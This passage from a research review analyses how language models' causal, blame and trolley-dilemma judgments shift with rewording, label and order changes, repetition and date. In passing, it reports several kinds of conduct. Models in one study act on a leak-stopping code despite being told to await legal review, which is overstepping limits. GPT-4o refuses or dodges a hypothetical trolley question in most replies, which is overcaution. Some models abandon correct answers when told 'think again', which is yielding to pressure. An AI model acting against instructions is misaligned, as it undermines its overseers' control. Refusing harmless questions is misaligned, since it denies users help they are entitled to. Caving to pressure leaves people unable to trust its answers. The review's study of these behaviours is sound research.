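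So the experts and the models were not really answering the same prompt. The theory-guided prompt is the closest to what the experts saw, because their guidelines also included instructions to consider knowledge, control and duty. Yet it raised the average match by only 1.5 points over the direct prompt, less than simply asking the models to reason step by step did. Naming the right considerations does not specify how much each one should count, or whether it applies to the person in question.

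### Responsibility for losing a kidney

The benchmarks described so far sort human answers into categories. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) instead compares models' average ratings with people's on a five-point scale. It takes its stories and human data from an earlier study of kidney transplants. In each story, two patients need the only available kidney. They are alike except that Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, so Patient A gets the kidney. Respondents rate whether Patient B is responsible for the habit, for the organ failure and for not being selected, from "definitely no" (1) to "definitely yes" (5).

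The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In the main experiment, each model answered all the questions about all the stories in one conversation, much as the human participants had. As a check, the researchers also asked each question in a new conversation. The last column of the table adds the average shift they reported from this check to the main results.

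| Patient B is responsible for | People | Models, one conversation | Models, each question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.43 | about 4.04 |
| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.76 | about 3.55 |
| Not being selected | 3.56 | 3.37 | about 3.52 |

When the questions are asked in one conversation, the models agree with people almost perfectly about the habit and fall slightly short on the other two questions. When the questions are asked separately, the models agree with people almost perfectly about not being selected but differ by nearly 0.4 on the habit. Hosseini and colleagues rightly consider one conversation the fairer comparison, because people also answered the questions in sequence. They add that their broad conclusions hold in both formats, and ratings of the habit do stay high. But people and models differ by 0.18 on organ failure, which is less than the 0.21 by which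 the models' average moved when the format changed, so we can't treat a gap of that size as a stable property of the models.

Extended reasoning also shifted the ratings. On organ failure, models that used it averaged 3.91, statistically indistinguishable from people's ratings, while models that did not averaged 3.66.

The gaps were much larger in a second set of stories with a seven-point scale. Agreement that not getting the kidney was Patient B's own fault averaged 4.84 among people and 2.90 among models. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign that models are less likely to accept the word "fault" than the word "responsible". But the stories also changed, because Patient B had given up the habit in all of the new ones and, in a third of them, could not have known that it was dangerous.

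Closer comparisons make the effect of the verb look small. When Patient B had known the risk, the models' average rating for fault was 3.82, or 47% of the way up the seven-point scale. In the first set of stories, when Patient B had given up the habit, their average rating for being responsible for not being selected was 2.92, or 48% of the way up the five-point scale. These two positions hardly differ, although positions on different scales are only roughly comparable.

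Whether the patient knew the risk seems to matter far more. The models' agreement that Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 when the patient had known the risk to 2.08 when the patient had no way of knowing. People's averages varied by only 0.41 across the conditions. A researcher who used only the cases where the patient knew the risk would have found that models and people gave similar ratings on this question.

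### When the prompt contains the finding

Nie and colleagues submitted an earlier version of their stories to BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The causal judgement task later became part of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks on which models in 2022 scored below the average human rater. The task has 187 stories, each with a yes/no question and a single correct answer, and models are instructed to say how a typical person would answer.

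The task asks a model to predict how most people would answer, which is different from asking it directly, "Did Billy cause the horse to break?" A model could take "cause" literally and answer yes to the direct question for both Billy and Suzy, and still predict that most people would pick out only Billy, without contradicting itself. A score on this task measures how well a model predicts human answers. A low score could mean that the model predicts people's answers poorly, or that it ignored the instruction and gave its own judgment.

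The single correct answer also hides how divided people were. For MoCa, Nie and colleagues describe converting the average ratings in the original papers to yes or no according to which side of the midpoint they fell on. The BIG-Bench version appeared before they collected their own yes/no answers, so its labels presumably come from that procedure. In one experiment they list, by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), an event that broke a rule got an average causation rating of 5.61 in one version of the story and 4.18 in another. On a seven-point scale both become "yes", though 4.18 is barely above the midpoint.

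Improving the instruction, by hand or with a search program like the one used on MoCa, can raise a model's score. Some changes only clarify the task, for example by stressing that the answer should be what most people would say. Others add information about how people judge causes. For example, a researcher could tell the model that people usually call an event the cause if it broke a rule, and usually deny that it was the cause if it didn't.

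An invented example shows how well a model could score by relying on such a sentence. Suppose a test has 100 stories. In 50 of them the person asked about broke a rule, and people answer yes in 42 of those. In the other 50 nobody broke a rule, and people answer no in 38. A model that applies the sentence mechanically, answering yes if the person broke a rule and no otherwise, would match people on 42 + 38 = 80 stories without making any causal judgment. Its score would measure whether it can spot a broken rule and follow an instruction.

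Given a few examples and the relevant passage, text-davinci-002 correctly identified whether a norm was a rule or a statistical regularity 97% of the time, and whether an event was normal 80% of the time. Yet it matched people's answers on only 37.8% of the causation stories. It could identify much of the information that people use, but did not use it as they do. A prompt that tells the model how people weigh this information might close much of that gap, but the agreement would then come largely from whoever wrote the prompt.

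Putting known findings in the prompt is reasonable when the goal is to forecast the majority answer in a familiar kind of experiment. It is unsuitable for testing whether models share the human tendency, because the prompt has already described that tendency. Researchers who want to try out a new experiment on models before running it on people have no finding to put in the prompt yet. A high score obtained with old findings in the prompt is therefore poor evidence that the method will work for them.

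Researchers can test whether a model adds anything to what the prompt gives it by using stories in which the stated rule is too simple. In the experiment by Icard and his co-workers, breaking a rule raised the average rating by 2.24 points when the outcome required both of two events, but by only 0.93 when either event would have been enough. The sentence about broken rules does not mention this difference, so if a model given that sentence also showed a smaller effect in the second kind of story, the sentence could not explain it. The festival experiment allows a similar check. People who saw both versions side by side stopped counting the missing green cap against Mark, but a model that followed the sentence literally would still count it against him.

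## Experiments that reword the story, the question or the instructions

Counting how many answers a new prompt changes requires comparing the answers to each story across prompts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this for blame with the 2,939 Reddit disputes used earlier for the noise floors. They gave each dispute to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B in its original form and in eleven edited forms. For a smaller set of disputes, they also changed the instructions around the text. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

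### Eleven edits to each dispute

A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the edited versions. The flip rates below are the share of verdicts that differed from the same model's majority verdict in three runs on the original text.

| Edit | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant sentence | "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season" | 8.1% |
| Remove a background sentence | The narrator no longer gives her height, age and weight | 7.9% |
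| Change a trivial detail | A conversation about a house now takes place over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Keep the narrator but drop the forum's language | "AITA for saying…" (am I the asshole) becomes "Am I at fault for saying…" | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | "I dated my ex" becomes "The main person dated their partner" | 27.3% |
| Add a remark against the narrator (three kinds) | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.5–12.1% |
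| Add a remark for the narrator (three kinds) | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 9.1–11.0% |

The first three are surface edits, which changed 7.5% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat that as largely noise because the average noise floor is 8.3%. But that floor measures how often three runs fail to agree, which happens more often than a single new run differs from their majority by chance. If a model gives a minority verdict on a dispute one time in twenty, three runs will fail to agree about 14% of the time, but a fourth will differ from their majority only about 6% of the time. On an evenly split dispute, the two figures are 75% and 50%. Chance alone should therefore produce between a third and two thirds of the 8.3%, or roughly 3% to 5.5%. The surface edits seem to have had a small effect beyond that, of about two to five percentage points.

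The persuasive remarks changed 10.8% of verdicts. Such remarks can give a fair judge new information, so the direction of the changes is more interesting than their rate. Adding that other people disapproved raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Adding self-justification was meant to help the narrator, but it also raised that share, by 1.9 points.

In one dispute, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. After an edit replaced his closing question about whether he had been wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The models may treat self-defence as a sign of low credibility, as Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest, but the edit also removed his expression of doubt. In another of their examples, the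 edit deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Such edits give a judge who gives credit for remorse a reason to be harsher.

Changing one sentence is also a mild test. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, rewrote whole scenarios while keeping every number and every morally relevant feature. They measured what the models did rather than whom the models blamed. In one scenario, a model monitors an industrial site where a leak is developing. It has been told to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to enter the code that would stop the leak. The researchers tested nine models, nearly all from 2025 or 2026, on three such scenarios, each at five levels of stakes and in five paraphrases, and ran each combination 100 times.

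For each level of stakes, Libert and colleagues subtracted each model's lowest rate of acting on any paraphrase from its highest. The largest gap was 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 for GPT-5.4 and 46 for Mistral Large, the steadiest model. With 100 runs per paraphrase, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

These are worst cases out of fifteen per model, so they don't contradict the 7.5% average for surface edits on Reddit disputes. On the leak, four of the nine models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalises instability, so paraphrasing hardly affected them. The large gaps presumably arise where a model is close to switching its answer. Even when one-sentence edits rarely flip verdicts, a full paraphrase still might.

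### What changes along with the narrator

The two point-of-view edits, dropping the forum's language and retelling in the third person, changed 24.3% of verdicts on average, far more than chance can explain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative even when the conflict is the same. But the edit that drops the forum's language keeps "I" throughout and still changed 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person retelling changed 27.3%, and if the effects simply added up, the switch from "I" would account for only 6 of those percentage points.

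Both edits changed the question. For the original posts, the prompt asked whether the poster "is the asshole" and offered the forum's own verdicts, such as "No Assholes Here". For the first-person rewrite, the labels were about who was "at fault". Someone who forgets to pass on a message is at fault for the missed appointment, but few people would call them an asshole. The third-person prompt mixed the two, asking whether the main person was "the asshole" and then offering labels about fault. After both edits, verdicts shifted from blaming one side towards blaming everyone or no one. The change from a word for bad character to a word for responsibility could well explain this shift.

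Retelling a dispute in the third person may change its meaning, even if the question and labels stay the same. "I asked politely and she screamed at me" is one party's version, and a careful reader allows for what the speaker may have left out. "The main person asked politely and the friend screamed" sounds like an established fact. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also instructed Gemini to describe events neutrally, which removes signs of anger or regret, and they acknowledge that their rewrites can subtly alter how prominent someone's intentions are. Two reviewers checked 100 edited texts of all kinds and agreed that all preserved the core conflict, although one noted unintended changes in 19 of them and the other in 8.

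The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of at least three things: a different question, a different source for the facts, and any remaining sensitivity to phrasing. Retelling the disputes in the third person under the original question would separate the effect of the question from the others. Giving people both versions would show how much allowance they make for the narrator's self-defense.

A model's verdicts may hold up under one kind of rewording and still change under another. In 37.9% of the disputes, verdicts survived the surface edits but flipped after a point-of-view edit. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a similar result for a model trained at Google DeepMind on moral dilemmas from classic novels. The training rewarded arguments that the model itself rated highly. Afterward, the model was more decisive and the order of the options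 no longer affected its choices, but reframing and the user's own views could still sway it.

### Changing only the instructions

In the instruction tests, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the text of the dispute unchanged. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One variant asked for the explanation first, and another moved the instructions to the system message, leaving only the dispute in the user's message. The last variant had no instructions, so the model received only the post and replied as it would to any user. The table shows how many verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt, on 100 unedited disputes per model.

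| Model | Noise floor | Explanation first | System message | Free-form advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Asking for the explanation before the verdict is the easiest of these changes to interpret, because the question and the labels stay the same. It raised the share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one from 15.2% to 20.5%. This could be an improvement if writing the explanation brings out something that an immediate verdict misses, but either way the judgment was not settled before the model wrote the explanation.

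The average for the system message depends heavily on GPT-4.1 and would be 17% without it. Its instructions, as printed, differ slightly from the standard ones, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe them as identical. For example, the standard prompt's definition of "No Assholes Here" includes the statement that nobody needs to be held accountable, but the system message leaves that out. The shorter definitions may have caused some of the flips.

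Free-form advice had the largest effect. Verdicts against the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies contained no verdict. A second model sorted these replies into the five categories, but unreliably. On a small sample with many unclear cases, it agreed with one human sorter on 48% of replies and with the other on 56%. It also chose "no verdict" about twice as often as the humans did. The 55% flip rate must therefore include many sorting errors.

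The fall in blame is harder to explain away. Even if every reply without a verdict actually criticized the narrator, the share blaming the narrator would recover only to about 30%. The model that sorted the replies was also much more reliable at judging simply whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. Across the full set of 1,200 original and edited texts, 775 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing the narrator, and 100 changed the other way.

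Free-form advice is a different task from choosing a verdict, though. Under the standard prompt, the model is "a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas" and must pick a label. Without that prompt, the model is replying to someone who has described a painful quarrel, and people giving such replies also often comfort first and judge later. The result matters most to anyone who wants to use labelled verdicts to predict what a chatbot will tell its users.

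Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that changing the instructions affects verdicts more than anything else they varied. But they measured the flip rates for instructions and for story edits on different mixes of disputes. They tested the story edits on the whole collection, where 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed only the other party, which is by far the most stable verdict. For the instruction tests, they chose equal numbers of texts for each of four verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's answers, so only a quarter of the texts had that stable verdict.

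The averages can be roughly corrected to match the original mix of verdicts. Across all four prompts, including free-form advice, 40.5% of verdicts against the other party changed at least once, compared with about 80% for each of the other three verdicts. If this one-to-two ratio also holds when the explanation comes first, the average of 22.8% corresponds to about 13% for verdicts against the other party and 26% for the rest. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of the original mix, so the corrected average would be 0.556 × 13% + 0.444 × 26%, or about 19%. The same correction lowers the figure for the system message to about 19% and the figure for free-form advice to about 45%.

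On that estimate, rearranging the instructions changes somewhat fewer verdicts than the point-of-view edits do, although 100 disputes are too few for a firm ranking. Only asking for free-form advice clearly changes more verdicts than the point-of-view edits, but it also changes the task and adds sorting errors. The noise floor would also be higher in the balanced sample, which contains more of the disputes on which models' verdicts vary when the same prompt is repeated. Still, a rearrangement with no bearing on who was at fault changes roughly one verdict in five.

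### Longer reasoning

If these flips come from answering hastily, models that reason at length first should flip less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four such models on the same 1,200 texts, using the three prompts that required a label. The most informative comparisons are between closely related models with and without the extra reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three prompts for 67.8% of texts, and for 69.2% with extended thinking. DeepSeek V3 did so for 58.6%, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, for 61.3%. With this many texts, either gain could be due to chance. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but those two models differ in more than how long they reason.

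When a model checked or reconsidered its view in its written reasoning under all three prompts, its verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did so. Different models tended to reconsider on the same disputes, so those disputes were probably the hard ones, and the gap doesn't mean that checking makes verdicts unstable. People similarly took longer over the kidney choices on which they wavered.

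### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) studied questions about what to do and what is allowed, not blame. He was checking a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which found that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, meaning it more often accepted killing one person to save five. Their prompt told the model that it knew the Trolley Problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and requested a yes or no and the number of people who would die.

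Himmelreich ran this prompt and several rewordings 100 times each. These are GPT-4o's answers, where "yes" means pulling the lever so that one person dies and five live.

| Prompt | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the problem, "Should I pull the lever?" | 14% | 17% | 48% | 21% |
| Names the problem, "Should you pull the lever?" | 38% | 59% | 3% | 0% |
| Names the problem, "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
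| Describes the situation, "Should I pull the lever?" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o took no side in 69% of its replies and objected to pulling the lever in only 17%, so the 14% does not show that it generally objects. Himmelreich argues that "Should I" makes the question look like a request for advice about a real killing, which sets off a safety response. He thinks the refusals hide a utilitarian default that appears once the question is about permissibility. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) similarly reports that ChatGPT had come to recognise the trolley dilemma and no longer advised for or against the sacrifice.

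The results for the other two prompts count against this explanation. The full description also includes the question "Should I pull the lever?", yet GPT-4o never refused it and answered "yes" every time, so "Should I" cannot be enough to cause refusals. The replies suggest a simpler reason for some of the refusals: the problem has many versions, and the prompt doesn't specify one. In some replies, GPT-4o asked which version was meant. The "Should you" wording also nearly eliminated non-answers, but most of the answers were "no". If GPT-4o would always have said "yes" had it not refused, these answers should have been "yes".

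The permissibility prompt also changed more than one thing, because as Himmelreich prints it, it leaves out the request for the number of deaths, as does the full description. Even if only the question had changed, the two wordings would not be equivalent, since a person can consistently say that pulling the lever is permissible without saying that one should do it. The jump from 14% to 99% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o contradicted itself, though it does show that neither figure can be used as an estimate of the other.

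In a second dilemma, where saving the five means pushing a large person off a footbridge, the effect of the wording depends on the model. Refusal rates are in brackets where they exceeded 2%.

| Answered yes to pushing | Named, "Should I" | Described, "Should I" | Named, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 2% (86%) | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% (55%) | 43% (30%) | 9% (3%) |

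On permissibility, GPT-4o-mini and o3 are at opposite ends. With the situation described and the question about what to do, o3 is far more willing to push than GPT-4o-mini. A researcher who used just one of these prompts could report either model as the more utilitarian. (GPT-4o-mini's "yes" may not mean much. When Himmelreich reworded the trolley question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, it still said yes 91% of the time.)

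### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich had already run the original trolley prompt 1,000 times on 5 March 2026, when GPT-4o answered yes 30.3% of the time. On 14 March it answered yes 14% of the time, with the same prompt, settings and dated version of the model. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had earlier got 41.5% from that version. The fall from 30% to 14% is too big to be chance with samples of this size, and the rate was stable within each session. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter outside the model, though he cannot rule out other changes in how the company serves the model.

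Separating the replies that took a side from those that did not makes the drift look less like a change of moral view.

| | Replies that took no side | Yes, among replies that took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl | 28% | 57% |
| 5 March 2026 | 49% | 59% |
| 14 March 2026 | 69% | 45% |

GPT-4o became much less likely to answer at all. The drop to 45% among the answers it did give is based on only 31 replies and could be chance. This pattern fits Himmelreich's suspicion about a filter. Answers in a study of blame or causation might therefore drift less if the questions rarely provoke refusals.

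*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) also found drift, over a longer period and in a different kind of judgment. Chatbots scored the same list of items every day, in a new order each day. For presidential actions, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from two runs on the same day. The new order was the likely reason, since one more day of news could hardly matter for actions taken months or years earlier. After 25 days, the scores from Gemini and three Claude settings had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, which is still less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated them from other models on a single day.

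A researcher who runs one prompt in March and a reworded one in April cannot attribute the whole difference in results to the rewording, because the model may also have changed. Running the variants in the same session, in mixed order, avoids this problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of twenty moral dilemmas, treats the date on which a company served the model as part of the system being measured.

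### Asking a causation question again

Fewer experiments change the instructions for causation questions. *SIPDO* (2025), a paper on automatic prompt improvement, lists two instructions for a set of causal-attribution questions. One, which scored 67.8%, is to identify the immediate and incidental causes, consider how they interact and then answer. The other, which scored 75.6%, is to decide whether someone brought the result about deliberately, and to answer "No" if they did not intend it.

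The instruction that scored better replaces the question about causes with one about intention. Billy did not mean to break the merry-go-round horse, so a model that followed this instruction would say he did not cause the damage, but most people say he did. An instruction can therefore raise the score on a particular set of questions, here by eight points, even though it misdescribes how people judge causes.

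In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked models the 187 causal judgement questions from BIG-Bench Hard, then repeated each question without rewording it. In one question, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is not. Both wires touch it, and the question is whether the black wire caused the short circuit.

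After the model answered, Pawitan and Holmes told it, "Please think again carefully." In a milder version, they first explained that they always ask for answers to be double-checked. In a third version, they used the milder wording after asking the model how confident it was. The table shows how often the answer changed.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please think again carefully" | 17% | 61% | 87% |
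| Milder wording | 4% | 50% | 71% |
| Milder wording, after a confidence rating | 2% | 33% | 1% |
| Match with the human label, first answer | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| Match after "Please think again carefully" | 66% | 60% | 45% |

At temperature zero, repeating a question from scratch changed only about 1% of answers, so the noise floor is negligible. All three models look almost perfectly consistent by that measure, yet one short sentence reversed most of Mistral's answers. Consistency on identical text is therefore weak evidence of how firmly a model will hold to an answer.

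People often say "think again" to someone who has made a mistake, so a model that has learned from human conversation has some reason to change its answer. The milder wording implies a mistake less strongly, and answers changed less often with it. Both models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4-turbo changed 86% of its wrong answers and 51% of its right ones, and the answers it kept matched the human label 89% of the time. Mistral changed all of its wrong answers and 80% of its right ones, which is closer to changing every answer automatically.

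Being newer or larger within a family did not make a model more likely to keep its first answer. Pawitan and Holmes report that the earlier Mistral Large was about as reluctant to change as GPT-4o. A longer procedure, in which the model planned its reasoning before it first answered, cut the rate at which GPT-4-turbo changed its answer from 61% to 20% and Mistral's rate from 87% to 45%. It did not reduce GPT-4o's rate, which was 17% before and 22% after.

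Pawitan and Holmes did not test the request to "think again carefully" on people. In the kidney study by Boerstler and his co-workers, people who had to confirm a choice rarely reversed it, but a request to confirm is a much weaker hint to reconsider.

### Several questions in one conversation

Researchers often ask for several judgments in a row, such as whether Billy caused the damage and then whether he is to blame. If both questions are in the same conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the text from which it predicts its second. A model that has just written that Billy caused the damage may be more likely to say he is to blame than if it had been asked only about blame. It might equally distinguish blame from causation more carefully, because it has already answered the causation question.

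There seems to be very little evidence on which of these happens. No study discussed here tests both orders of the cause and blame questions. The closest is the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, where asking each question in a new conversation shifted the averages. That shift could be due to the earlier questions, the earlier answers or the other stories in the conversation, and the comparison doesn't separate them. Reversing the question order would help, as would inserting a fixed first answer that the model had not chosen.

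Studies of other kinds of questions suggest that the sequence of questions can affect a model's answers, and that this effect differs between models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that how strongly a model's answers to survey questions affected its later answers depended on the model, its release and the system message. *CAPE* (2025) reordered the items of personality questionnaires. Two GPT models kept stable profiles, as people do, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B did not, especially when all the items about one trait were grouped together.

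*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) includes human data from the same experiment, which asked about affordable housing near to and far from the respondent's home. Asking about the near case first shifted the main estimate by 0.10 to 0.37 in four open models and by 0.04 in people (margin of error from about −0.17 to 0.24). Two of the models' shifts, 0.10 and 0.16, fall within the human range, so people could be equally sensitive without the experiment detecting it. Only the two shifts of 0.37 lie clearly outside that range, and the researchers did not test the difference between models and people directly. Wasson and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people.

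Inconsistent answers in a conversation are not necessarily caused by the order of the questions. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gave models closely related moral cases in separate prompts and had them apply the same ethical theory throughout. In the worst setting, 78% of the answers were inconsistent, even though the models could not see any earlier answers. A test of whether asking about cause before blame changes the ratings therefore also needs to ask each question alone, several times.

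### Irrelevant text in causal problems

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) added irrelevant text to causal problems and tested more than 20 models. They asked how likely an event was, not who or what caused it. For the merry-go-round, such a question would be "The horse is broken and Suzy was on it. How likely is it that Billy was on it too?" A model could answer this well and still disagree with people about whether Billy caused the damage.

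Each problem describes two independent causes that can each produce the same effect. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. Rain is very likely if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, but the wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinkler was on. This is called explaining away, and Dettki and colleagues measure it as the probability given to rain when the sprinkler was off minus the probability when it was on. Answers of 80% and 50% would give a score of 0.30. People scored about 0.1, and most models scored much higher.

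The second measure covers cases where nobody has looked at the lawn. The problem describes the causes as independent, so learning that the sprinkler is on should not change the estimated probability of rain. People tend to change their estimate anyway, but most models do not.

The researchers then inserted either sentences from an unrelated problem, such as a definition of interest rates, or meaningless filler. Many models showed less explaining away, and in more of them one cause affected the probability given to the other, though still less than in people. Asking the models to reason step by step mostly restored explaining away.

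Dettki and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers were consistent with one another. They assumed that the effect occurs with probability b when neither cause is present, and that the two causes, when present, produce it with probabilities m₁ and m₂. With both present, the effect has probability 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂). If a cause is absent, its factor drops out. For example, if b is 0.1 and each cause produces the effect 80% of the time, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 82% with one cause and about 96% with both. The researchers chose the values that best fitted ten of a model's eleven answers and used them to predict the eleventh. Irrelevant text made the fit worse, most of all when random strings had replaced the names of the causes. Step-by-step reasoning again reversed much of this decline.

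The results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost identically in all eight combinations of real or random names, added text or none, and direct or step-by-step answers. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent when it answered directly and much more consistent when it reasoned first. Reasoning helped more clearly here than in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's work on blame, perhaps because these problems state a rule that the model can work through, while a quarrel between flatmates does not. The 48 students who supplied the human answers saw only the original problems, so we don't know how much an irrelevant sentence about interest rates would have affected their answers.

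## Experiments on yes/no answers, option order and labels

A question with fixed answers has to name those answers and list them in some order. If a model suspiciously often says "no" when told to "Answer yes or no", the reason could be the word itself, its position as the last option, or the negative verdict it expresses. The experiments that try to separate these explanations mostly use moral dilemmas in which the model chooses what to do, and none tests judgments about who caused an outcome or who is to blame.

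### The same act as "yes" and as "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) used reworded yes/no questions to compare people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all models from 2024 or earlier. In a rewording like this, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. These are the only two options, so answering "no" to both questions is a contradiction.

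Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and the four models answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The second study had 474 new participants and used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. The third used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also drew on. Unlike people, the models leaned toward answering "no" in all three of these studies.

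404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in the everyday conflicts, the lean toward "no" ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points in the four models and averaged 4.6 points in people. With a 33.7-point lean, a model that endorses an act 60% of the time when endorsing it means answering "no" would endorse it only about 26% of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes".

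The models also favoured doing nothing, and a single question can't distinguish that from a bias toward "no". Answering "no" to "Do you quit your job?" could reflect either bias. Also asking "Do you stay?" helps separate them, because doing nothing then requires a "yes". The preference for inaction was large. The models chose to help others about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

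In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned to work as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Tuning a model therefore doesn't always produce the lean toward "no", but tuning it for chat may, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

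### Disagreement or the word "no"?

Survey researchers have long known that people show the opposite tendency, called acquiescence, in which they tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect in people and tests for it in five models. The questions were about legal texts, for example whether a clause in a contract was valid or void. A neutral prompt offered "valid" and "void" as the answers. Other prompts offered "yes" and "no" as answers to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

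In English, changing the neutral question to a yes/no question raised the number of answers against the first option ("valid" in this example) by 31% to 203%, which is the reverse of acquiescence. Braun also reports that four of the five models answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then means that the clause is valid. He concludes that the models lean toward "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

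His published counts do not support that conclusion. He compares the "no" answers to "Do you disagree?" with the neutral answers for "void", but answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means "valid". A fairer test compares the two yes/no questions with each other. If a consistent respondent says "no" to "Do you agree?" in 30% of cases, they should say "no" to "Do you disagree?" in the other 70%. If the two "no" shares add up to more than 100%, the respondent leans toward "no", and if they add up to less, toward "yes". These are the shares for the 3,394 English questions, with totals calculated before rounding.

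| | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 41% | 74% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 8% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 102% |

Four of the models lean toward "yes" on this pair of questions, as an acquiescent person would, and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. All five rejected the first option more often in the yes/no format than under the neutral prompt, so the format clearly changed their answers. A bias toward answering "no" can't fully explain this, because they also rejected the option more often when doing so required a "yes".

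### "Case 1" or "(A)"

Models can also prefer one answer when the question doesn't ask for a "yes" or "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In one scenario, the car either kills three elderly people crossing on a red light or swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The prompt called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked which was better.

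Oh and Demberg replaced those labels with "(A)" and "(B)" and changed nothing else. The choice changed in 53% of pairs for Llama 2 7B, 38% for Mistral 7B, 36% for Llama 3 8B and 20% for Llama 3.1 70B. A model that guessed at random would change its choice in 50% of pairs. These are small or old open models, and the researchers did not repeat the identical prompt to measure random variation. For the 70B model, putting two vertical bars between the parts of the prompt changed only 11% of choices. That figure includes any random variation, so the new labels had an effect on this model well beyond it.

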